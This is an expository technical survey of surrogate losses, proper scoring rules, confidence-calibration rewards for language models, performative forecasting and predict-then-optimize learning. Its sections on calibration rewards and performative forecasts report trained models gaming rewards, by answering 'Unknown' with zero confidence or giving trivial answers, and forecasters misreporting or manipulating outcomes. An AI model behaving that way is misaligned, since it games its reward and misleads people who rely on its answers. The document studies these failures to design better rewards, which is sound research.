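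A strong penalty on large weights has a similar effect to changing the loss, because it keeps every score near zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that, as the penalty grows, the solution for any twice-differentiable convex potential approaches the solution for the unhinged loss. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's result on capped weights, because here the engineer sets the penalty after seeing the data. It also means that heavily penalized logistic regression can fail in the same way as the unhinged loss.

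### Linear rules with a margin

Without further assumptions, a low error rate ν for some linear rule implies nothing about the error rate of the linear rule that minimizes a convex loss (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012, *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*).

In a simple example, emails have a single feature x. Ordinary mail makes up 98 percent, half of it spam at x = 0.01 and half legitimate mail at x = −0.01. The other 2 percent are outliers with the opposite pattern, legitimate mail at x = 1 and spam at x = −1. Calling an email spam when x is positive gives an error rate of 2 percent. As the weight on x rises from zero, however, the loss on ordinary mail falls at a rate proportional to 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, while the loss on the outliers rises at a rate proportional to 0.02. The weight that minimizes the loss is therefore negative for any calibrated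 convex loss, and the resulting filter misclassifies 98 percent of the mail.

A margin assumption rules this out. Let the feature vectors have length at most 1, and suppose that some linear rule with weights of length at most B achieves a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the data. Ben-David and colleagues show that the rule minimizing the hinge loss then has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. The first rule has no hinge loss on the data that meet the margin and a loss of at most B + 1 on the rest, so its average loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimizer's average loss is no higher, and its error rate can't exceed its average loss. With B = 10 and ν = 1 percent, the bound is 11 percent. In the example with outliers, a margin of 1 at x = 0.01 requires a weight of 100, and the bound exceeds 100 percent.

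No convex loss has a worst-case error below half the hinge loss's limit, as long as that half is under 50 percent. Some convex losses are much worse, with worst-case error growing at least as fast as B² for the squared hinge loss and e^B for the exponential loss, until it reaches a constant. Ben-David and colleagues' lower bound for the logistic loss grows only linearly in B when B is large. With unrestricted functions, the logistic and exponential losses had nearly the same regret bound, so a comparison of losses for one model class may not hold for another.

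### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

H-consistency bounds build the model class into the guarantee. For a classifier h in the class H, with R_H the lowest error rate in the class and S_H the lowest surrogate risk, they have the form

R(h) − R_H + M_R ≤ Γ(S(h) − S_H + M_S).

M_R and M_S are the minimizability gaps of the two losses. For the surrogate,

M_S = S_H − E[lowest expected surrogate loss at x that any member of H attains].

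The gap is the extra loss from using a single function for every input. M_R is defined the same way, with the error count as the loss.

The four noisy examples provide a number for every term. Let h be the linear rule that minimizes the logistic loss.

- R(h) − R_H is the excess error over the best linear rule. Measured on noisy labels, h is wrong 50 percent of the time and the best linear rule 10 percent, so this term is 0.40.
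- M_R is zero, since the best linear rule already makes the best decision on every example.
- S(h) − S_H is zero, because training has reached the minimum.
- M_S is 0.561 − 0.325 = 0.236, where 0.325 is the average loss if every example could have its own best score.

For the logistic loss, Γ(0.236) is about 0.66, so the bound limits the excess error to 0.66. The actual excess error is 0.40. The whole right-hand side of the bound comes from the minimizability gap, which neither more data nor longer training can reduce. According to Zhong, one cannot hope to estimate or minimize this gap.

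In this example the H-consistency bound is no tighter than the classical one. Linear rules with unlimited weights can give any single nonzero input any score, so M_S equals the familiar difference S_H − S_min. The two bounds come apart when the class limits its scores. Zhong works out the case of linear rules whose intercept lies between −B and B. For the hinge loss, the bound becomes

R(h) − R_H + M_R ≤ (S(h) − S_H + M_S) / min(B, 1).

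With B = 0.1, the right-hand side is multiplied by ten. An input with all features at zero gets its score from the intercept alone, so the score is at most 0.1, and a wrong decision there may add only a tenth as much hinge loss as it would with B = 1. But M_S compares h with scores that the class can reach, which makes the gap smaller than S_H − S_min. Recently, Mohri and Zhong proved linear bounds for smooth convex losses, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) extended the bounds to preference losses, including the one used in DPO.

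Some losses have no useful H-consistency bound. Zhong studies "max" losses, which replace the hinge in Crammer and Singer's multiclass loss with any convex, nonincreasing function. Zhong proves that with more than two classes, any H-consistency bound for these losses must allow at least 50 percentage points of excess error. This holds for linear rules, networks with one hidden layer, and the set of all functions.

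Suppose an email is equally likely to belong in the work folder or the personal folder, and never belongs in promotions. If work scores higher than personal, that lead becomes a deficit of the same size when personal is correct, so by convexity no scores have a lower expected loss than a three-way tie. A program that gives all three folders the same score and breaks ties in favor of promotions therefore minimizes the expected surrogate loss, but it is always wrong when it could be right half the time.

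Zhong also finds that max losses regain a linear bound if some member of a sufficiently flexible class labels every input correctly, though label noise breaks that condition. They also have a useful bound if the loss is nonconvex and capped at 1 for wrong answers. Convexity causes the same problem when an adversary can alter each input slightly before classification. Even with two classes, any bound for the standard convex losses permits at least 50 percentage points of excess error, while the capped loss still has a useful bound.

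### When the inputs change

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a company might train a spam filter on office mail and then install it for students, who receive a different mix of emails. This is covariate shift if any given email is equally likely to be spam in both places.

Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in training and q(x) its frequency in use. With unrestricted functions, excess error is an average over inputs of a quantity that is never negative, so if q(x) is at most W times p(x) for every x, the new excess error is at most W times the old one. In the earlier example, spammers raised one kind of email from 2 to 50 percent of the mail, so W was 25, and the excess error grew by exactly 25 times, the most the bound allows. If the new mail includes kinds of email that never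 occurred in training, W is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the excess error.

A model class is well specified if it contains a function that is best at every input. That function minimizes the average loss for any mix of inputs, so unlimited training data lead to it both before and after a shift, provided the data cover the new inputs. In a 2000 paper on covariate shift, Shimodaira studied the misspecified case, where the class has no such function. The minimizer is then a compromise across inputs, and it depends on where the data lie.

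The straight line that fits y = x² with the least mean squared error depends on the range of x. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. If x is uniform between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. The first line has a mean squared error of 0.0056 on its own range and 1.34 on the other, about 240 times as much. At x = 2, it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The relation between x and y is the same on both ranges, and no amount of data from the first range would improve the line's predictions on the second. If we could also fit quadratic functions, either range would give y = x² exactly.

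Linear classification has the same weakness. With ten penalizers for every puller and large-margin example, the linear rule that minimizes the logistic loss on the noisy labels classifies the penalizers correctly but misclassifies the puller. An unrestricted function would still give every example a score of 2.20. The result of DPO with a limited policy class similarly depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

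### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for the change in mix by multiplying each training example's loss by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Inputs that are rare in training but common in use then count for more. The weighted average over the training distribution equals the ordinary average over the new one:

E_p[w(x) · loss] = E_q[loss].

Suppose 90 percent of the training inputs for the curve lie between 0 and 1 and 10 percent between 1 and 2, and these proportions are reversed in use. The weights are then 1/9 on the lower range and 9 on the upper. With unlimited data, unweighted training gives the line y = 1.62x − 0.44, which has a mean squared error of 0.26 on the new mix. Weighted training gives y = 2.38x − 1.21, which has an error of 0.06, the lowest possible for a straight line on that mix.

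Weighting increases the variance of the fit, because a few heavily weighted examples now determine most of it and chance patterns in them matter more. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of examples by the average of w² over the training data, which is 8.1 here. A thousand weighted examples are then equivalent to roughly 123 ordinary ones from the new mix. If only 1 percent of the training inputs came from the upper range and all the new inputs did, a thousand examples would be equivalent to 10.

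As a compromise, Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in this example become 1/3 and 3, and the fit is the best line for an even mix of the two ranges. That is not quite the right target, but by the same rule of thumb, a thousand examples now count as 360.

When the model is well specified, weighting has this drawback and no long-run benefit, because the unweighted fit already converges to the right function. Ge and colleagues proved in 2023 that in this case, under suitable conditions, ordinary maximum likelihood is as good as any method up to a constant factor. For the logistic loss, maximum likelihood means minimizing the unweighted average loss. They also showed that it loses this property when the model is misspecified, where weighting can be better. An engineer therefore has to judge how wrong the model is before deciding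 whether to weight. Weighting also usually requires estimating the weights by comparing unlabeled inputs from the two settings. If the training data contain no inputs of some kind, p(x) is zero for those inputs and the weight is undefined, so only new labeled examples can help.

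## Scoring rules for forecasters and for language models

A filter that moves spam to a folder only needs to predict which label is more likely, but a filter that deletes spam needs a probability, because its owner may want to delete an email only if it is at least 99 percent likely to be spam. Grading probabilities is awkward because we observe only outcomes, such as whether an email was spam or whether it rained. A scoring rule compares the reported probability q with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

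Absolute error is an obvious choice and a bad one. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70 percent chance and loses |q − y| points. The expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the forecaster reports 100 percent. The Brier score, from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, uses the squared error instead. If the true chance is p, the expected squared error is

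p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so honesty is the best policy.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Higher scores are better in the paper's convention. If q is the forecast probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is −(q − y)². The log score is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Both are strictly proper, and the log score with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after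 a forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance, the forecaster loses 0.98 points under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. For a forecast of 0 percent, the Brier loss is 1 and the log loss is infinite.

### A convex function behind every proper score

McCarthy characterized the proper scores for events with finitely many outcomes in 1956, Savage developed the theory in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version. Let G(p) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the event has chance p. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p).

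Now hold the report q fixed and vary the true chance p. The expected score is p times the score if the event happens plus 1 − p times the score if it doesn't, which is a straight line in p. If the score is proper, this line never rises above G and touches it at p = q. G therefore lies on or above a straight line through each of its points, which makes it convex. The argument also runs backwards. Any convex function G yields a proper score whose expected value is the height of the tangent at q:

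expected score of q = G(q) + G′(q)(p − q).

The score is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. The regret from reporting q when the truth is p is the gap between the curve and the tangent,

G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q),

which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it equals (p − q)², and for the log score it is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the reported one.

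Classification accuracy is also a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. If a forecaster gets 1 point for being on the right side of one half, G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, and its graph is a V made of two straight lines. The score is not strictly proper because a report of 51 percent scores the same as one of 99 percent.

The convexity of G also means that honest forecasters score better on predictable events. An honest forecaster's average Brier score is about −0.05 in a town where the chance of rain is always 5 percent, and −0.25 where it is always 50 percent. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing scores from different sets of events. Meteorologists have tried to correct for difficulty with "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Skill scores are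 generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, however, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting approaches zero as the number of independent forecasts grows. The higher scores for predictable events do no harm as long as the forecaster cannot influence which events occur or are counted.

### Margin losses as scoring rules

The filters in the earlier sections produce a score v that can be any number, so an engineer who wants a probability has to convert it. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call the conversion a link, and a proper loss combined with a link a composite loss. The logistic loss is a composite loss, made from the log score and the link q = σ(v). (Reward models use the same pair to fit comparisons.) For any differentiable margin loss φ that is a composite loss, the link has to be

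q = φ′(−v)/(φ′(−v) + φ′(v)).

For the exponential loss this gives q = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). Applying the more familiar σ(v) to a booster's output gives the wrong probabilities. For example, an email with a 70 percent chance of being spam has a best score of 0.42, but σ(0.42) is 60 percent.

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether minimizing a loss puts each prediction on the correct side of one half, but the owner of the deleting filter needs each prediction on the correct side of 0.99. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss for probabilities is strictly proper if and only if it is calibrated in this sense at every threshold between 0 and 1. They also restate an older result that every proper loss, once shifted so that perfect predictions have zero loss, is a weighted sum of classification losses, one for each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights threshold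 c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at one half.

With unlimited data and a rich enough model class, these weights don't matter, because every strictly proper score leads to the true probabilities. When the model class can't represent the true probabilities, the weights determine which errors remain. Suppose an engineer with such a class must choose between two spam filters. The first reports 60 percent for a kind of email whose true chance of being spam is 50 percent, and the second reports 1 percent for an equally common kind whose true chance is 10 percent. The Brier regrets are 0.010 and 0.008, so the Brier score favors the second filter. The log regrets are 0.02 and 0.14, so the log score strongly favors the first.

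### Means, medians and variances

Scores can also elicit quantities other than probabilities. Suppose a parcel takes 1 day to arrive four times out of five and 16 days otherwise. A forecaster scored by squared error should predict the mean, 4 days, and one scored by absolute error should predict the median, 1 day. Absolute error failed for rain because it rewards predicting the median outcome, which is 1 when the chance of rain is 70 percent.

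A quantity is elicitable if some score makes reporting its true value the unique best choice. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) lists the mean, the median and other quantiles as examples, and the variance as a counterexample. Suppose a score did elicit the variance of a parcel's delivery time. A parcel that always takes 0 days has a variance of zero, and so does one that always takes 10, so zero would be the best report for both. Zero would then also be the best report for a parcel equally likely to take 0 or 10 days, because the expected score for any report is the average of its expected scores for the first two parcels. But the third parcel's variance is 25, so no score can elicit the variance.

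Lambert, Pennock and Shoham turned this argument into a general test in 2008. A continuous quantity that isn't constant over any range of distributions is elicitable if and only if every mixture of two distributions with the same value also has that value. The mean and the median pass this test, but the variance doesn't. A designer who needs the variance can still get it by eliciting the means of X and X², then subtracting the square of the first from the second.

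### A language model that states its confidence

Developers often train reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead ask the model for an answer and a confidence q. Their method, RLCR, pays

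reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Here the model chooses the event that it forecasts, since it picks the answer whose correctness it is predicting. The preference for predictable events could then become a problem. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, has a perfect Brier score. But suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. Using the formula for the expected squared error, the expected reward is

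p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and it is then p². The expected reward is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, 0.25 for one with a 50 percent chance of being correct, and 0.49 for one with a 70 percent chance. At the best confidence for each answer, the one more likely to be correct therefore always has the higher expected reward.

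The log score breaks this. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest model expects

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The model now scores higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, than by giving one with a 50 percent chance of being right. The wrong answer still earns 0, while the other earns 0.5 − 0.69 on average, or about −0.19.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

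| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six unfamiliar data sets | Calibration error on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

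RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. The second model, a classifier, came fairly close to RLCR, but it requires running two large models.

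A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. On CommonsenseQA, one of the unfamiliar data sets, the conventionally trained model stated 85 to 100 percent confidence on every question and still looked well calibrated, because it happened to get about 90 percent of them right.

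The guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar data, where the error was 0.21, because the calculation only identifies which behavior gets the most reward on the training questions. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. Training also doesn't always reach the optimum. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

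### Rewards that secure both accuracy and calibration

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have both properties. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is optimal if

f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q·w(q)

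for some function w that is never negative. This is the condition for a proper score, and w corresponds to Reid and Williamson's weight on each threshold. For better answers to earn at least as much as worse ones, only one more condition is necessary:

f(0) ≥ g(0).

At the lowest confidence, being right must pay at least as much as being wrong.

To show that an honest model's expected reward, W(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), never falls as p rises, it is enough to check that f(0) ≥ g(0). Because honest confidence is already optimal, a small change in stated confidence has no first-order effect on expected reward, so W′(p) = f(p) − g(p). The derivative of f − g is w, which is never negative. If f(0) ≥ g(0), then f(p) ≥ g(p) for every p, and so W′(p) ≥ 0.

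RLCR's reward only just passes, with f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers f(0) to −1, and the reward fails. With the log score, f(q) falls without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus for correctness can make the reward pass. A developer can fix this by giving the log term a smaller weight and keeping stated confidence away from 0 and 1.

The condition can also be interpreted in terms of quizzes, building on work by Kalai and colleagues. In a quiz with threshold t, a correct answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only for someone more than t confident. Stating a confidence of 80 percent amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below 0.8 and leaving the others blank. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of scores from such quizzes, plus constants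 that favor correct answers or are neutral.

They tested several rewards on Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, a smaller model from the same family as Damani and colleagues' model. The table gives the accuracy under each reward on their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, and on the easy part of DeepMath-103K, a mathematics data set.

| Reward | Expected reward when honest | Giving up pays if p is below | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy |
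|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | p² | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 2p² − p | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log | p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Under the last two rewards, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence, and on HotpotQA the relative loss was greatest on the hard questions. Damani and colleagues had seen the log version collapse only on an artificial task, where the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution and its accuracy fell to zero. Their log-trained model still scored 59.5 percent on HotpotQA, but they tested it with both relevant paragraphs present. Tan and colleagues also found almost no damage on the intact version of HotpotQA. A bad reward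 can therefore look harmless if the model can answer most of the evaluation questions.

Dropping the correctness term is worse. Damani and colleagues trained a model for accuracy, then continued training it on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Passing the test does not ensure good accuracy after a finite amount of training. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores passes, but it left accuracy on easy DeepMath questions at 33 percent, possibly because its expected reward is only about p²/2 when the chance of success, p, is small. Early improvements on hard questions therefore add very little reward. RLCR has the same weakness in a milder form. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 5 percent adds 0.0024 to its expected reward, compared with 0.04 for a plain correctness reward.

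*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to models that give several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty, so a better answer still always earns more. On a medical data set where several diagnoses can be plausible, a model trained to list three diagnoses found 0.77 correct ones per case, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model. But its first answer was correct in 43 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the RLCR model.

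### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts influence the event they predict. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Let f(q) now be the true chance of the event after the forecaster publishes q. An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(q) = q.

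Suppose the only honest forecast of a bank run is 70 percent, and each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is about 77 percent, which makes the true chance about 71 percent. The forecaster gives up a little accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. If each extra point instead raises the true chance by half a point, the best-scoring forecast is 100 percent, and the true chance is then 85 percent.

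The convex function G explains why this happens with every strictly proper score. Near an honest forecast, a small misreport costs an amount proportional to its square, but it changes the predictability of the event in direct proportion. Some small misreport is therefore profitable unless G happens to be flat there. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the size of the error for any optimal report strictly between 0 and 1:

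q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q)/G″(q).

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if a smooth influence function is drawn at random, then with probability one no honest forecast strictly between the extremes is optimal. In their simulations of forecasts over five outcomes with random linear influence, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10.

For events with two outcomes, the formula implies that the error can be kept small by choosing G so that G′/G″ is small everywhere. An exponential, G(q) = e^(Kq), makes the ratio 1/K, but it also makes the stakes very uneven. In the first bank example, keeping the error to 1 percentage point takes K = 20, and a small misreport then lowers the expected score about nine million times as much near 90 percent as near 10 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any score achieving such accuracy has stakes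 that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, this fix is impossible, because for every proper score there are cases where the error is at least proportional to the forecast's influence.

Developers can instead change the training procedure by collecting outcomes under the current forecast, fitting the next forecast to those outcomes as if they were fixed, and repeating. If this process converges, the final forecast is honest but may be unwelcome. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all honest. Repeated fitting leads to 10 percent from any starting forecast below 60 percent, and to 90 percent from any above it.

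Sometimes forecasters can't publish a forecast they believe, because publishing it would make it wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of an epidemic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one for cases with distancing and one for cases without it. If the forecasts affect cases only through the decision whether to distance, both have correct values.

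Proper scores still don't guarantee honest conditional forecasts, because we observe outcomes only for the chosen action. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds 50 percent of the time and another 25 percent, and a decision maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better option succeeds only 20 percent of the time and is honest about the other, the decision maker picks the worse option, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected score improves to −0.19.

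Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores cannot solve this problem in general, but they describe workarounds for particular settings. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, she can pay the forecaster based on how well things turn out for her. The forecaster then has no incentive to mislead her, and adding a small accuracy score secures an honest forecast for the chosen action if she knows a minimum gap in value between any two actions. Alternatively, she can use several outcomes to estimate how unpredictable the event was and correct the score for it, leaving only the penalty for inaccuracy. This method needs at least two outcomes for each action under the same forecast, so it can't score a prediction about a single bank.

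Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) removes the preference for predictable events by making forecasters compete. Each earns its own score minus its rival's, so neither gains when an event is easier for both to predict. Hudson proves that this zero-sum competition lets a decision maker obtain honest conditional forecasts and take the best action, and that no other symmetric way of scoring forecasters jointly does so. In a toy experiment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes. The same training also stopped manipulation in a model that had already learned it, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

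## Predicted costs handed to an optimizer

A navigation app predicts the travel time on each road, then computes the fastest route. Operations researchers call this predict-then-optimize. It is the classical setting closest to a reward model, with travel times in place of rewards and a route planner in place of policy training. Drivers care about how long the trip takes, not how accurate the predictions were. The target loss is therefore decision regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one (here, the extra travel time).

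Suppose a highway takes 10, 30, 32 and 34 minutes at traffic levels x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are equally common, while a back road always takes 25 minutes. An engineer predicts the highway time with a straight line in x. The line with the least squared error is 15.4 + 7.4x, and the table compares it with a steeper line, 15 + 15x.

| Traffic level | Highway | Back road | Least-squares prediction for the highway | Steeper line's prediction |
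|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 15.4 | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 22.8 | 30 |
| 2 | 32 | 25 | 30.2 | 45 |
| 3 | 34 | 25 | 37.6 | 60 |

The mean squared error is 24 for the least-squares line and 218 for the steeper one. But at traffic level 1, the least-squares line sends drivers onto the highway, which is 5 minutes slower than the other route, so its average regret is 1.25 minutes per trip. The steeper line always leads to the faster route. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) and *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) give similar two-route examples. In Liu's example, the least-squares line switches routes when x is 4, although it should switch near 1.

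### The SPO loss and its surrogate

Let c be the vector of actual costs, S the set of allowed decisions, and cᵀw the total cost of decision w. Write w*(c) for the cheapest decision in S when the costs are c. Elmachtoub and Grigas define the SPO loss of a prediction ĉ, named after their paper's title, as its decision regret:

SPO(ĉ, c) = cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c).

Costs vary from day to day, so even the best prediction has some loss. If the highway takes 20 or 60 minutes with equal probability and the back road takes 35, the back road is faster on average but takes 15 minutes longer than the highway on half the days. Because total cost is linear in c, only the average costs matter for the decision. Liu shows that a prediction's excess SPO risk equals its regret calculated with every cost at its mean.

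Like the number of misclassified emails, the SPO loss is hard to train on directly, because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps where two routes tie. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the error count is a special case of the SPO loss, in which the optimizer chooses between two labels.

Their convex surrogate, SPO+, is an upper bound on the SPO loss. To derive it, write z(ĉ) for the lowest predicted cost of any decision. The decision that looks cheapest has a predicted cost of exactly z(ĉ), so subtracting 2ĉᵀw from its actual cost and adding 2z(ĉ) changes nothing. Letting w range over all of S, and taking the maximum, can then only raise the value:

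SPO(ĉ, c) ≤ max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2z(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c).

This bound is not yet convex, because z is concave. The last step replaces z(ĉ) with ĉᵀw*(c), the predicted cost of the decision that was actually best, which is never lower:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − cᵀw*(c).

With two routes the formula becomes much simpler. If the faster route saves D minutes and the predictions give it an advantage of D̂ minutes (negative if they favor the slower route), then

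SPO+ = max(0, D − 2D̂).

This is a hinge loss. It is zero once the predicted saving is at least half the actual saving, and it equals D when the predicted costs are equal. In the table, the steeper line has zero SPO+ loss at every traffic level, while the least-squares line has a loss of 9.4 at level 1.

### Why consistency needs symmetric costs

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent if the predictor can be any function and, for each input, the cost distribution is symmetric about its mean, its density is positive everywhere, and only one decision is optimal at the mean. The prediction that minimizes SPO+ is then the mean. At the minimum, the average of w*(c) must equal the average of w*(2ĉ − c). These averages are equal when ĉ is the mean, because 2ĉ − c is then the mirror image of c and, by symmetry, has the same distribution.

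Travel times are rarely symmetric, because accidents cause long delays and nothing causes equally large savings. Suppose the highway saves 10 minutes on 80 percent of days and loses 50 on the rest. It is then 2 minutes slower on average. If the app predicts that the highway saves s minutes, with s between −25 and 5, the expected SPO+ loss is

0.8(10 − 2s) + 0.2(50 + 2s) = 18 − 1.2s.

The loss is lowest at s = 5, so the app sends everyone onto the highway. With two routes, minimizing SPO+ always selects the one that is faster more often, even when the other is faster on average and so has lower regret. The route that is faster more often is also faster on average when the difference in travel times is symmetrically distributed.

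Least squares doesn't require symmetry, because its minimizer over all functions is the mean. Here the mean is s = −2, which picks the back road. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge that least squares is also consistent, so the case for SPO+ depends on the model class being limited. In their shortest-path experiments, the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the model became more misspecified. A linear model trained with SPO+ also beat a random forest, which is much more flexible.

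### Corners and curves

*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) proves regret bounds for SPO+ with rates that depend on the shape of the feasible region S.

| Feasible set | SPO+ excess that guarantees regret below ε | Regret bound with n examples |
|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron (flat sides and corners) | proportional to ε² | proportional to n^(−1/4) |
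| Smoothly curved set, such as a ball | proportional to ε | proportional to n^(−1/2) |

Halving the regret bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for a polyhedron and 4 times as much for a curved set. Both rates hold when the model class contains the true mean costs.

The difference comes from how the best decision responds to a small prediction error. On a polyhedron, the best decision can jump from one corner to another. If one route is ε minutes faster on average, a prediction error slightly larger than ε leads to choosing the other route, with a regret of ε, but raises the expected SPO+ loss by only about ε². On a disk of radius 1, the best decision points directly away from the cost vector. A prediction that is off by a small angle φ rotates the decision by φ, and the regret is only about φ²/2 times the length of the cost vector. Regret and surrogate loss both grow with the square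 of the error in this case, so the bound is linear.

The bounds need stronger conditions than consistency does. Suppose the highway saves very nearly 9 minutes on half the days and loses very nearly 7 on the others. It saves 1 minute on average, but every predicted saving between about −3.5 and 4.5 has an expected SPO+ loss of about 8. Predicting −1 therefore picks the wrong route but has almost no excess SPO+ loss. Liu and Grigas use a similar example to show that symmetry and a positive density are not enough. For polyhedra, they also require the density of the costs to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density. For curved sets, they require the distribution to be the same in every direction around its mean after rescaling, and they limit its spread relative to the mean. For squared error, they credit Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan with a simpler bound, in which excess regret is at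 most the diameter of S times the square root of the excess squared error.

An engineer can also smooth the decision itself. In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of γ/2 times the squared length of the decision w to the predicted cost. The penalty hedges against prediction errors and makes the decision change continuously with the prediction. They prove that a matching version of SPO+ is consistent if γ is below a threshold that depends on the mean costs. Above that threshold, training can settle on a predictor that remains suboptimal however much data the engineer collects.

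A chatbot's policy fits the same framework. Its expected reward is linear in the probabilities it gives to the responses, and the set of possible probabilities is a polyhedron with one corner per response. Without a penalty, the optimizer puts all the probability on the response with the highest score. The KL penalty makes it shift probability gradually instead.

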